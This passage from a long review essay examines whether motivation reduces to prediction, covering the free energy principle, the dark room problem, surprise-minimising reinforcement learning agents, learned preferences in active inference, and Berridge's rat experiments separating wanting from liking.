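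They suggest instead that a creature knows that everything changes, so its beliefs about the room become less certain over time. Eventually the room seems uncertain enough to leave, in the hope that somewhere else will be safer for a while. This explanation fits the dark room less well than it fits an animal whose hiding place a predator might discover. Someone sitting in the room can check every minute that nothing has changed there, but they can't check their beliefs about the outside world, which go out of date. Growing uncertainty therefore seems to favour staying in at least as much as leaving.

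### Whether any behaviour could count against the theory

Seth and colleagues call the free energy principle "a framework, not a testable hypothesis" and judge it by the hypotheses people derive from it. Friston has gone further and called falsifiable hypotheses "a hangover from classical inference". Van de Cruys and colleagues, by contrast, say their account makes highly testable claims. On their account, once a researcher has specified an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, everything the organism does should follow from minimising long-term prediction error. They think ordinary psychology is what's hard to test, since it explains charity by saying that people want to be charitable.

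These positions are compatible if the first is about the principle and the second about particular models. But the strength of the second depends on the method for specifying initial expectations, which mustn't rely on the behaviour to be explained. Sun and Firestone also observe that calling something a framework doesn't settle how much it explains. Reinforcement isn't a falsifiable hypothesis either, but the claim that it explains everything people do was falsifiable and turned out to be false.

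Sims partly defends Friston. Many philosophers deny that a good scientific theory has to be falsifiable, and almost nobody doubts that natural selection is an empirical theory, even though its link with biological function also looks true by definition. But the comparison helps Friston less than it seems to, because biologists can use the colours of moths and trees to predict which moths birds will eat. A theorist of surprise minimisation would likewise have to use something other than behaviour to predict which states a creature's model makes probable.

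Klein argues that every solution to the dark room problem has a serious drawback. In his view, solutions that rely on predictive brain mechanisms either don't fit the facts about motivation or require more computation than a brain could carry out. The free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a useful, literally false idealisation, like the frictionless plane in physics. Sims isn't much troubled by this last option, since the laws of physics may be idealisations too. But an idealisation can't support the claim that creatures really want things because they expect them.

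In *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) responds to Sun and Firestone with one reason to doubt the mechanism. In the standard version, higher levels of the brain receive only the error in their predictions. Suppose someone opens their front door and finds an elephant in the living room. If the error signal indicates only that the prediction was wrong, the brain has to keep guessing. With 1,024 equally likely possibilities, this would take about 512 guesses on average, which is too slow for an animal facing a lion. If the signal is detailed enough to identify the elephant at once, it is no shorter than a plain description of the elephant, and the brain has also had to send the useless prediction.

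Klein grants that error signals work well for some tasks, including controlling movement and learning from rewards. But he argues that matching behaviour isn't enough, because brains have limited space, energy and time. Researchers can therefore test the expectation account in a way that doesn't depend on which priors a theorist chooses, by asking whether a real brain could run the proposed mechanism within those limits.

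### A spider and a coral

In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) describes a dark room in nature. A male funnel-web spider spends nearly all his life in a den, where he ambushes passing prey. He is fed and safe there, but no female will come to him, so to mate he has to go out into a dangerous and unpredictable world. Godfrey-Smith argues that staying in for another day always reduces surprise, and that if some members of a population stay in and others take the risk of leaving, the population will soon contain only descendants of those that left.

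Seth replies to the dark room problem that living things must let some conditions change to keep others stable. An animal leaves its burrow, for example, to keep its blood sugar steady. Godfrey-Smith answers that a spider that leaves its den to reproduce isn't keeping anything stable, since its body is fine in the den.

A better reply is that an adult male's model gives a high probability to wandering and meeting females. The den then has high surprisal for him, as the dark room did for the person in the table. This reply is coherent, but it removes the connection between value and survival that Friston's argument relied on. The spider's prior would lead him out of the states in which he survives, so his survival can't explain why he has that prior.

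Godfrey-Smith's other case is harder to answer. Some corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once, in response to environmental cues. Fertilisation can occur if other corals of the species release theirs at the same time. Two corals might each release when their models predict they will, one on the right night and the other a week late. Because both act as predicted and neither ever senses the result, their surprisal can be equally low, even though only the first has offspring.

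A defender could say that the prediction belongs to the population. Sims says that Hobson and Friston treat each generation as a Bayesian update on the last, so that evolution predicts which bodies will suit their surroundings. The arithmetic matches. If half the corals carry a gene for good timing and leave nine surviving offspring for every one the others leave, 90 per cent of the next generation will carry the gene. Bayes' theorem likewise raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 when the evidence is nine times as likely under that hypothesis as under the alternative.

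But the change here is in how common a gene is, and no coral has predicted anything. Godfrey-Smith says that "prediction" has become a metaphor. He adds, crediting the philosopher Paul Griffiths, that the population-level claim does not limit how an individual behaves. It is compatible with spiders that hide and spiders that wander, as long as the successful ones leave more descendants.

Natural selection does not always favour predictable results either. Biologists have shown that it sometimes favours genes whose carriers vary little in how many offspring they have. A lineage that doubles every year grows fourfold in two years, while one that stays level in a bad year and triples in a good one grows only threefold, although both average a factor of two a year. But if the variable lineage grows ninefold in the good year, it outgrows the steady one. Predictable reproductive success can also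 be zero, as it is for a male spider who never leaves his den.

### Artificial agents that minimise surprisal

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested what artificial agents could achieve with no goal except minimising surprisal. Each agent keeps a running estimate, p, of how probable each state is, based on the states it has met so far in the current episode. The reward for reaching state s is ln p(s), so familiar states give the most reward. This is Friston's equation for value, except that the agent learns p from experience and is given no prior preference. The agents use ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise their total reward.

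Berseth and colleagues tested surprise-minimising agents in settings where trouble arises even if the agent does not seek it. In Tetris, falling blocks fill the board unless the player arranges them into complete rows, which then disappear. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and stopped losing, matching an agent penalised for each loss. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, and another stayed on a pedestal while objects struck it. Agents rewarded for novelty did badly at all these tasks. In Tetris they piled up ever more varied patterns of blocks, and in the cliff task their humanoids jumped off the edge.

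Minimising surprisal didn't always work. On a moving treadmill, the humanoid learned to jump forward but not to walk properly. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chased the agent, and it could reach a safe room only through doors whose positions changed each time. Searching for the doors raised surprisal at first but greatly lowered it later, so an agent minimising long-term surprisal should have searched for them, but this one didn't explore enough. It reached the safe room reliably only after the researchers added a reward for visiting unfamiliar states. A similar reward improved the humanoid's walking. These results partly support Seth and colleagues, since exploration did reduce surprisal in the long run. They also show that an agent trained to minimise long-term surprisal can fail to explore enough to do so.

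To see which settings suit their method, the researchers compared the entropy of the states visited by agents that minimised surprisal, sought novelty or acted at random.

| Game | Novelty-seeker minus random agent | Surprisal-minimiser minus random agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (*DefendTheLine*) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

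In Tetris, a random player already produces about as much disorder as a novelty-seeker, and it takes skill to produce less. The sum is therefore well below zero. In the Atari game Berzerk, a random player's states are nearly as orderly as the surprisal-minimiser's, so the agent can gain little by learning. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason. They say that in a stable world such an agent may find low entropy trivially, as it would by sitting in a dark room.

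The successes also depended on what the agent expected early in each episode. A game of Tetris starts with an empty board, so the agent first comes to expect nearly empty boards, and clearing rows keeps the board that way. When the researchers started the agent's model with a checkerboard pattern instead, it arranged the blocks towards a checkerboard. The agent was minimising surprisal in both cases, and in ordinary Tetris the states it started out expecting happened to be the ones a human player wants.

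Later researchers have mostly combined low surprisal with another objective. Berseth and colleagues had already found that adding a bonus for low surprisal to an ordinary reward speeds up learning and reduces falls in a humanoid learning to walk. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applies the same idea to a simulated system that steers energy use through prices. The agent's main reward was for its effect on energy use, and the bonus worked best with a weight of about 0.12. Energy use was steadier with the bonus.

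Ovalle and Lucas (2020), in *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control*, changed what the agent expects. Their agents played Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to keep flapping and pass through gaps between pipes. They argue that familiar sights are a poor guide to staying alive in such a fast-changing game. They therefore gave each agent a signal that was 1 while the bird was in the game and 0 when it wasn't, and had the agent minimise the surprisal of that signal alone. Even an untrained bird lasts roughly 19 to 62 time steps, so the agent soon comes to expect a 1, and crashing then has high surprisal.

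The agent comes to seek the signal it has usually received, which makes the signal more frequent and the preference stronger. Ovalle and Lucas did not specify that being in the game was good, but they did choose which signal the agent should monitor. Survival was the right choice for a bird that only has to stay in the air, though the same signal would keep a male funnel-web spider in his den.

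## Whether an expected state is a belief or a desire

The agents that learned to keep a bird in the air used a single probability both to represent what usually happened and to determine what they tried to bring about. Most philosophers of action would assign these roles to two different mental states, belief and desire. A woman who takes an umbrella believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If she enjoyed getting wet, the same belief wouldn't lead her to take the umbrella.

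The Humean theory of motivation is named after David Hume. As Junker and colleagues state it, a deliberate action always has both a belief and a desire behind it, desires are not a kind of belief, and only desires can motivate. "Desire" here covers any attitude in favour of something, including admiration and the judgement that an action is a duty. The theory is neutral on whether every basic desire is for pleasure. A hedonist can accept the theory and add that every basic desire is for pleasure, and Butler could have accepted it while insisting that hunger is a desire for food.

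Philosophers often explain the difference between beliefs and desires by their direction of fit. Beliefs should change to fit the world, while desires call for the world to change to fit them. If a map shows a bridge that doesn't exist, someone should correct the map, but if an engineer's plan shows one, someone should build the bridge. Neither beliefs nor desires have to be conscious. Yon and colleagues count patterns of activity in the sensory systems as belief-like states, and the brain's unconscious scoring of outcomes as desire-like.

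An anti-Humean denies that there are desires separate from beliefs but can still accept both directions of fit, by holding that some beliefs move people to change the world. The expectation account seems to be a theory of this kind, because it explains action by what a creature expects.

### How a prediction can act like a desire

A prediction can act as a belief or a desire, depending on its precision relative to the sensory evidence. In the earlier example, the brain predicted a body temperature of 37 °C, the senses indicated 35 °C, and the prediction had nine times the precision. With those weights, the body has to warm up to match the prediction. If the weights were reversed, the brain would instead revise its prediction toward 35 °C.

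| Precision of the prediction | Precision of the senses | Estimate | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | (9 × 37 + 1 × 35) / 10 = 36.8 °C | The body |
| 1 | 9 | (1 × 37 + 9 × 35) / 10 = 35.2 °C | The prediction |

When the senses have more weight, the estimate drops to within 0.2 degrees of the sensed value, which leaves little for action to correct. The prediction has the same content under both weightings, but it acts like a desire with the original weights and gives way to the senses, as a belief would, when the weights are reversed.

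Active inference explains voluntary movement in the same way. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the signals that the muscles and joints would send if the arm were already up. Reflexes then move the arm until those signals arrive. Meanwhile the brain has to give less weight to the signals showing that the arm is still down, because otherwise they would correct the prediction.

Andy Clark extends this explanation from movements to desires in general, which he calls "varying forms and time-scales of prediction" in a phrase that Junker and colleagues quote. Someone who wants coffee predicts what they would observe if they went and got some, and the precision of this prediction determines how strongly it moves them to act. On this view, one kind of state serves as both belief and desire.

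As before, a prediction firm enough to serve as a target is a poor guide to how things are. A household thermostat avoids this problem because it has a thermometer as well as a setting, so it can measure 35 degrees while set to 37.

Yon and colleagues make this objection about movement. A single state can't represent both that a person's hand is by their side and that they would like it to be holding a mug. Yet people keep track of their hands while moving them, and if something unexpectedly disturbs a reach, they see this and adjust. A defender could reply that the brain gives less weight only to signals from the muscles and joints, and still uses vision. That may be right, but then the predicted position and the seen position are two states, the first working as a goal and the second as a belief. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish goals from beliefs,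 and object only to the claim that no level does.

### Predictions that must resist evidence and yield to it

In *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), Klein raises a dilemma for theories like Clark's. A prediction that drives action has to resist evidence, or the brain could remove the mismatch by giving up the prediction. But people also learn that things they used to pursue are no longer worth pursuing, and then the prediction has to change.

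Suppose a woman predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water" with probability 0.99, because she drank on 99 of the 100 occasions when she was thirsty. She is then shipwrecked and goes thirsty 100 times without a drink. If she counts these occasions as evidence, the probability falls to 99/200, or about 0.5, and the prediction loses much of its power to make her look for water when she needs it most. If the prediction rested on a million occasions, another 100 without a drink would hardly change the probability, and she would keep looking.

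Now suppose that she is at home and reads that her tap water is contaminated. She should stop drinking it at once, but a prediction firm enough to last through the shipwreck won't change because of one notice. Adding an exception for contaminated water wouldn't be enough, because the prediction would also need exceptions for seawater, religious fasts and water that belongs to someone else, and it is implausible that anyone's prediction includes them all. A Humean can explain the case more simply by saying that she now wants bottled water instead of tap water and her other beliefs stay as they were.

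The water example is weaker than it looks, because the notice didn't change the woman's basic values. She still wants to be hydrated and healthy. Clark could say that she stubbornly predicts being hydrated and healthy, while her predictions about which water she will drink change easily. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) reports a similar defence. Its proponents say that some predictions, which they call "first priors", are innate and concern the bodily states typical of a creature's kind. The creature then predicts whatever actions it expects to bring about those states.

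This reply works for the tap but not for changes in what people like for its own sake. Carruthers's diner couldn't bear the thought of chicken for weeks after a night of illness. She might feel the same even if she learned that a virus had made her ill and the chicken was safe. Her innate predictions about her body would be unchanged, and her beliefs about chicken would give her no reason to avoid it, but she still wouldn't want it. Klein's dilemma is more serious in cases like hers.

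Klein draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that "any values can go with any credences", where a credence is a degree of belief. Two football supporters can agree that the home team has a 70 per cent chance of winning while one hopes it will win and the other hopes it will lose. This would be impossible if wanting a result were the same as confidently predicting it.

Lewis also tried to prove that a desire can't be a belief about what is good. Suppose that how much a man wants to go to a party always equals how probable he thinks it is that going would be good. He gives a probability of 0.5 to going and 0.5 to going being good, and he thinks the two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. Then he learns that at least one of the two is true. This leaves three combinations with a probability of 1/3 each, so the probability that going is good rises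 to 2/3. He goes in two of these combinations, and going is good in only one of those two. If he learned that he was going, the probability would fall to 1/2, and he would want to go less just because he had found out that he was going. Lewis thought this was absurd, because how desirable something is shouldn't depend on whether it will happen.

*Desire Beyond Belief* argues that anti-Humeans can avoid this result. A word like "here" refers to different places depending on where the speaker is, and what "right" and perhaps "good" refer to may similarly depend on the speaker's situation. The man's belief that it is good to go may then be a different belief after he hears the news.

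Even if Lewis's proof succeeds, it doesn't refute the expectation account. On that account, wanting to go means expecting to go, whether or not one believes going is good. The football supporters are a more direct problem, and the account can handle them only by using separate probabilities for what each supporter forecasts and what each prefers.

### Optimistic and preference versions

Junker and colleagues argue that both sides have been conflating two theories. They call one optimistic predictive processing, the theory behind the optimism reply to the dark room problem. Its only states are predictions with different degrees of precision, and Klein's dilemma applies to it.

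An optimistic creature also has to be wrong about its surroundings. Real environments are often cold or short of food, but the creature has to keep expecting warmth and food to go on looking for them. In one early simulation, Friston and two colleagues first showed an agent the correct sequence of actions without letting it intervene. Once the agent could act, it made its observations match the sequence it had learned. The agent had only experienced things going well, so the simulation avoids the difficulty of learning what to want in a world where things go badly.

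Two further objections concern precision. Something has to raise the precision of the right prediction at the right time, so that a hungry person predicts lunch and a tired one predicts sleep. If the person does this by deciding what matters most, the theory has explained desire by appealing to another desire. Junker and colleagues also describe a donkey halfway between two equally attractive bales of hay. If its predictions of eating from each bale are equally precise, nothing in the theory favours one over the other. This objection isn't very strong, because random activity in the donkey's brain could break the tie, and many reward-based models also break ties at random. Junker and colleagues reply that random activity would mean the options weren't equal, but a donkey can value two bales equally and still need something like a coin toss to choose between them.

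The other theory is preference predictive processing, which Friston and several colleagues introduced in 2015. In this theory, a creature compares policies by their expected free energy and keeps three separate stores of information. The first, A, holds the probability of each observation in each state of the world. The second, B, holds the probability that each action will lead from one state to another. The third, C, holds the prior preference. There are standard rules for updating A and B from experience, but the usual models have no such rule for C.

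Junker and colleagues' agent, which prefers red but finds only blue, shows why it matters to separate preference from forecast. Suppose that its preference, C, gives red a probability of 0.9. The agent starts with no idea what colour its world is, so its forecast of red is 0.5, as if it had already seen one red patch and one blue one. After it sees 98 blue patches, its forecast of red falls to 1/100, while C still gives red 0.9. Blue now has a surprisal of 0.01 nats under the forecast but 2.30 nats under C. If the agent later learned of a red patch beyond the hills, it would still have a reason to go there.

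The same separation helps explain self-control. An optimistic dieter has to predict stubbornly that she won't eat any cake. A dieter whose preferences are separate from her predictions can recognise that cake would satisfy a preference and still follow her diet, because she assigns more precision to the policy of dieting.

Junker and colleagues conclude that the contents of C are desires in all but name, because they are a standard for choosing actions and evidence about the world doesn't change them. This is convincing, and it solves the problem of the football supporters, who can share a forecast and differ in C. But it means that the theory is Humean. Proponents of predictive processing used to say that it could explain the whole mind with a single kind of state. They now have to choose between a simpler theory with only predictions, which can't explain how people learn new values or want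 what they don't expect, and a theory with separate preferences, which can explain more but divides the mind much as reward-based theories do.

### Learning to prefer whatever happens

Supporters could try to keep both advantages by having creatures learn their preferences the way they learn everything else. Sajid and colleagues tried this in simulations of a frozen lake, a three-by-three grid with a frisbee in one square and a hole in another. An agent that entered either square had to stay there for the rest of its 15 moves.

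In the ordinary version of the task, the researchers set the agents' preferences themselves, giving the frisbee a log preference of 4 nats and the hole −4. These preferences make the frisbee e⁸ (about 2,981) times as probable as the hole. When the frisbee stayed in one place, these agents scored 99.88 out of 100 on average. Agents with no preferences scored 50.03, because they ended up in the hole about as often as they found the frisbee.

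The researchers then let agents without preferences acquire them by counting the outcomes they observed at each time step. Each agent's tally became its prior preference. Suppose the tally for the fourth step starts with one mark each for the frisbee, the hole and plain ice. If the agent is in the hole at that step on each of its first five attempts, the hole has six of the eight marks. Its prior preference is then 0.75 for being in the hole and 0.125 for having the frisbee.

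Agents did learn to seek whichever they happened to find first, the hole or the frisbee. In further simulations, the agents also had to learn how the lake worked, which gave them a reason to explore. They still came to prefer the hole, and after five attempts they went straight to it. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) uses a similar rule. After every step, the program multiplies what the agent has just encountered by a learning rate and adds the result to the tally. The update doesn't depend on whether the encounter benefited the agent.

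Sajid and colleagues don't regard the hole-seekers as failures, because they count an agent as successful if it settles into a consistent way of behaving and keeps it up, whatever an observer thinks of the result. They accept that this would be undesirable if the aim were to solve a problem someone had set. But their standard seems wrong for living things as well. After twenty years of counting, the woman whose back hurt on four days out of five would have a prior preference of about 0.8 for pain, yet she buys painkillers to relieve it.

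Junker and colleagues raise a similar objection with the example of a diner in an Italian village who can't read the menu. The diner orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than any other dish, concludes that spaghetti is a favourite, and orders it for life. Real diners can tell from a single mouthful whether they like a dish, and they tire of dishes they eat every night. Some preferences, such as the aversion to pain, don't seem to need any learning.

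Counting also removes the separation between forecasts and preferences. Suppose the agent that prefers red learned C by counting, and its initial preference was equivalent to a count of nine red patches and one blue one.

| | Before exploring | After 98 blue patches |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of red | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Preference for red, if C is fixed | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Preference for red, if the agent learns C by counting | 0.90 | 0.08 |

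After seeing enough blue patches, the counting agent will both expect blue and prefer it. Keeping preferences in a separate store makes little difference if the same evidence changes both in the same way. Junker and colleagues conclude that creatures need some other way of learning what to value, and suggest that supporters could borrow one from reinforcement learning.

Most researchers who build active inference agents supply the preferences in some other way. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes agents that use the reward function of an existing task, and others that learn from an expert's demonstrations. These methods work, but they rely on values that someone already has. An agent that learns from an expert comes to prefer the expert's goals, and the theory doesn't explain why the expert has those goals. Torresan and colleagues say that researchers have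 largely overlooked how to specify preferences.

### What remains if "belief" means a probability distribution

Defenders of the expectation account often complain that critics take the word "belief" too literally. In this literature, a belief is just a probability distribution, and a creature doesn't have to regard it as true. The textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, which Junker and colleagues quote, describes replacing value with prior belief as "an apparently strange move" for anyone trained in reinforcement learning. The move is less strange if "belief" means only a probability distribution. Junker and colleagues agree about the word, and point out that a probability distribution has no direction of fit of its own. It works as a belief or a desire depending on how the rest of the system uses it.

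Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer's (2022) defence of the theory in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* brings it close to Junker and colleagues' position. They distinguish models of movement, which don't need desires, from models of decision-making, which do. No term in the decision models is labelled "desire", but some represent what an agent wants and how strongly. They illustrate this with simulated agents that leave a dark room for different reasons. They think the mathematics can also improve on everyday psychology by distinguishing the drive to find things out from the drive to obtain a reward.

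This reply answers the objection that the expectation account confuses wanting something with thinking it will happen, but it also removes most of what made the account surprising. The bold claim that creatures want what they believe will happen becomes the claim that what they want can be written as a probability distribution. A reward theorist can accept this weaker claim, because exponentiating any reward function produces such a distribution.

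The free energy principle doesn't establish the bolder claim, though some of its supporters take it to imply that there are no goals or desires, only systems that predict their surroundings. Junker and colleagues answer that a person could have ordinary desires and still fit the principle if it means only that anything that persists behaves as if it were minimising free energy.

Some of the expectation account's substantive claims survive. One is that brains control movement by predicting sensations instead of issuing commands, which physiologists can investigate whatever they think about desire. Another is that creatures weigh information against their other preferences as expected free energy specifies, which leads to predictions about their choices. A third is that a creature can pursue its preferred outcomes without feeling anything. This is incompatible with the hedonic account of motive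 but compatible with the Humean theory, which doesn't require desires to involve pleasure.

Krupnik defends the more ambitious position that the distinction between belief and desire is unnecessary. Bacteria don't need desires, because signals pass directly from their receptors to the molecular motor that moves them. A honeybee, unlike a bacterium, can watch a scout's dance to the end before flying off to forage. Krupnik thinks desire depends on this ability to put off acting, and reserves the word for motivation that is deliberate, emotional and conscious. Krupnik holds that even this kind of desire consists of inferences, including inferences about which policies to be confident in.

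Krupnik's argument shows that much behaviour doesn't need desires in the ordinary sense, but planning may still need a Humean distinction, because the planning creatures in Krupnik's theory compare policies by how well they lead to preferred outcomes, as Junker and colleagues' agent does. Krupnik also accepts the awkward consequence that people with disorders of mood and motivation desire those disorders despite the suffering they cause. Yon and colleagues describe people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who feel a strong urge to do things they believe will have no effect. It is easier to say that these people have an urge that conflicts with their beliefs, and perhaps with their other desires, than that they want the disorder.

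Krupnik gives feelings an important role in setting precision, as do Kiverstein and colleagues. This could answer the earlier question of what raises the precision of the right prediction at the right time. A hungry person feels bad, the feeling increases the precision of predictions about eating, and those predictions move the person to eat. But if feelings determine which predictions lead to action, they are part of what explains motive, as in the hedonic account. To avoid this conclusion, an expectation theorist would have to show that feelings consist in predictions, or in changes in how well predictions are doing.

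## Experiments that separate wanting, liking and predicting

If feelings determine which predictions lead to action, a creature that feels pleasure normally should also be motivated normally. Kent Berridge and his colleagues began testing a similar idea in rats in the 1980s, and found that pleasure and motivation don't always go together. Their later experiments also raise the question of whether an animal can be drawn to something it has learned is bad.

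### Faces and effort

Rats can't report pleasure, so experimenters infer it from their facial reactions to tastes. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats react in much the same way. Berridge counts the licking as "liking" and the gaping as disgust. Experimenters can deliver a solution into a rat's mouth through a tube, which lets them measure "liking" even in a rat that makes no effort to eat. They measure "wanting" by what an animal does to get something, such as how readily it approaches or what obstacles it will climb over.

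These measures changed how neuroscientists think about dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to influence others. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that most researchers in the 1980s, themselves included, thought dopamine produced pleasure. But drugs that block dopamine receptors had no effect on "liking" for sugar. The researchers then used a toxin to remove 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine from the relevant parts of rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet they licked their lips normally when sweet liquid reached their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, so their facial reactions weren't just fixed reflexes. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without "liking" it more.

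The evidence from people is similar. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, and patients give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them. In other studies, suppressing dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they liked them.

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson argued that dopamine gives rewards and their cues "incentive salience", a quality that grabs attention and draws an animal closer, which they call "wanting". In their theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems lastingly over-reactive to drug cues, so "wanting" grows while "liking" stays the same or declines. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026) attributes "liking" to different brain circuits from "wanting".

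### What is left of the hedonic account

The rats without dopamine show that enjoying food isn't enough to make an animal seek it. A hedonist could reply that animals are motivated by the pleasure they expect rather than the pleasure they feel, and that these rats enjoyed the sugar once they tasted it but couldn't look forward to it. But this version of the hedonic account is hard to reconcile with addiction, because some people crave a drug that they no longer expect to enjoy much.

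These results don't refute hedonism about what is worth having, because it isn't a theory of what motivates people. So far, they don't refute reinforcement hedonism either, since past pleasure could have made the drug attractive. They are also compatible with Carruthers's view that desire contains pleasure at the thought of an outcome, which needn't match the pleasure of getting it. Shenhav goes further in *The affective gradient hypothesis*, proposing that affect, or feeling, is the only kind of value that drives action.

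The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls doubts that "wanting" and "liking" are as separate as Berridge thinks. In *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (2023), he proposes that genes specify certain things as rewards, and that the same specification makes an animal both work for a reward and have an emotion on receiving it. This would be an efficient way for evolution to build an animal, and it explains why wanting and liking usually occur together. But the two could share an origin and still depend on separate mechanisms, and the rats without dopamine had lost only wanting.

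### A cue for disgusting salt

Reinforcement hedonism makes a prediction that experimenters can test. An animal shouldn't be attracted to a cue that it has only ever associated with something unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with 12 rats. (This is Mike Robinson. Berridge's co-author on addiction is Terry Robinson.)

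At the start of each trial, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and a tube then delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

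One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without solution. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. They treated the sugar lever as before and largely ignored the third lever, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more active.

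The experimenters delivered the salt again only later that day. It now produced 40 times as many "liking" reactions as on any earlier day, and fewer than half as many disgust reactions. When the experimenters repeated the test five days later, after the rats' sodium had returned to normal, the lever had lost most of its appeal.

### Why a stored value can't explain the approach

In many theories of learning, an animal stores a single number for how good a cue has turned out to be. It updates this number using the reward prediction error, which is the reward it receives minus the reward it forecast:

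new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose that the salt is worth −1 to a rat with normal sodium, and that after 50 pairings the lever's stored value is also about −1. The injection doesn't change this stored value, so on the first test trial the lever is still worth −1 and the rat should retreat. Seeing the lever without the salt can only raise the value towards zero. If the salt is now worth +1 and the learning rate is 0.2, the rat would have to taste it four times after the injection before the lever's value became positive (−0.6, −0.28, −0.02, then 0.18), but the real rats approached the lever before they had tasted the salt again.

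In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), Zhang, Berridge and colleagues had already proposed that the brain combines what it has learned about a reward, r, with a factor for the body's current state, κ. This factor is 1 if the body is in the same state as during learning, and higher if the need has grown. In one version the brain multiplies r by κ, and in another it adds the natural logarithm of κ to r. Multiplying can't turn a negative value into a positive one, so only the second version can fit the salt result. If r is −1 and κ is 10, the lever's value becomes −1 + 2.30, or 1.30. But Zhang and colleagues say that the right version depends on the situation, which gives them some freedom to choose it after seeing the result.

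An expectation theorist can explain the change with a prior preference that depends on the state of the body. Robinson and Berridge accept that the rats must have remembered that the lever meant saltiness. In active inference, this memory is a forecast of a taste, and the injection can change the prior preference without altering the forecast. For example, the prior preference might give a salty taste a probability of 0.05 when the rat's sodium is normal and 0.9 when it is low.

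| Value of the salt lever (invented figures) | Normal sodium | First sight of the lever with low sodium |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value | −1 | −1 |
| Learned value plus the logarithm of κ | −1 | 1.30 |
| Log preference for a salty taste over its absence | −2.94 | 2.20 |

Wild animals often run short of salt, so natural selection could have given rats the preference even if this rat has never been short of it before.

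This explanation works only if the prior preference isn't learned from what usually happens. An agent that learns its preferences by counting outcomes would have valued the salt more after each of the 50 pairings, and its counts wouldn't have changed overnight. Rewards also can't just be states familiar from an animal's own life, since the salt was equally familiar before and after the injection.

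Reward theorists can also make value depend on the body's state. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) describes a reinforcement learning agent with a "drive" that measures how far its body is from a healthy balance. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) applies a similar idea to the salt result. The salt experiment is strong evidence against stored values, but it doesn't favour prior preferences over rewards that vary with need.

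Both kinds of theory also have trouble explaining why the rats approached the lever. During training, salt arrived in their mouths whatever they did, so going to the lever had never helped them get it. A rat that chose its actions by their likely outcomes would have had no reason to approach, whether it scored those actions by reward or by expected free energy. In some earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats did not repeat actions that had once produced salt until they had tasted salt while deprived. A planner with the right prior preference should have repeated those actions at once. Rats seem to do better when a distinctive cue is present, even if approaching it achieves nothing.

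Incentive salience explains this pattern better, because in that theory the cue itself becomes attractive. Berridge traces the idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue takes on some of the motivating properties of its reward. Toates added in the 1980s that bodily need changes how attractive a cue is, much as it changes how pleasant food is.

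The result is a serious problem for reinforcement hedonism, since these rats had never had any pleasure from intense salt. Robinson and Berridge allow that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find a lever attractive, but that doesn't explain why they chose the salt lever over the third one. Carruthers's kind of view fits the result better. More than 80 per cent of the rats made "liking" faces at the salt lever, so perhaps the thought of salt had become pleasant and drew them to the lever. The faces came near the end of each presentation, after the approach had begun, but this doesn't rule out an earlier pleasure, since a brief or mild one might not show on a rat's face.

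Dopamine's role in the change is uncertain. When salt-deprived rats saw the lever, activity rose sharply in brain regions that receive input from dopamine neurons, most of all in the nucleus accumbens, a region important for motivation. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that blocking dopamine receptors in that region did not change salt appetite. Dopamine may affect salt appetite elsewhere in the brain, or it may matter more for how strongly a cue attracts the rats than for the appetite itself.

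### Attraction to an electrified rod

The salt had become pleasant by the time the rats wanted it, but in *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) made other rats attracted to something that seems to have stayed painful. They used a gene to make neurons respond to light in the central amygdala, a region involved in responses to both rewards and threats. In one group the gene worked in all types of neuron there, and in another only in neurons with D1 receptors, one of the main kinds of dopamine receptor.

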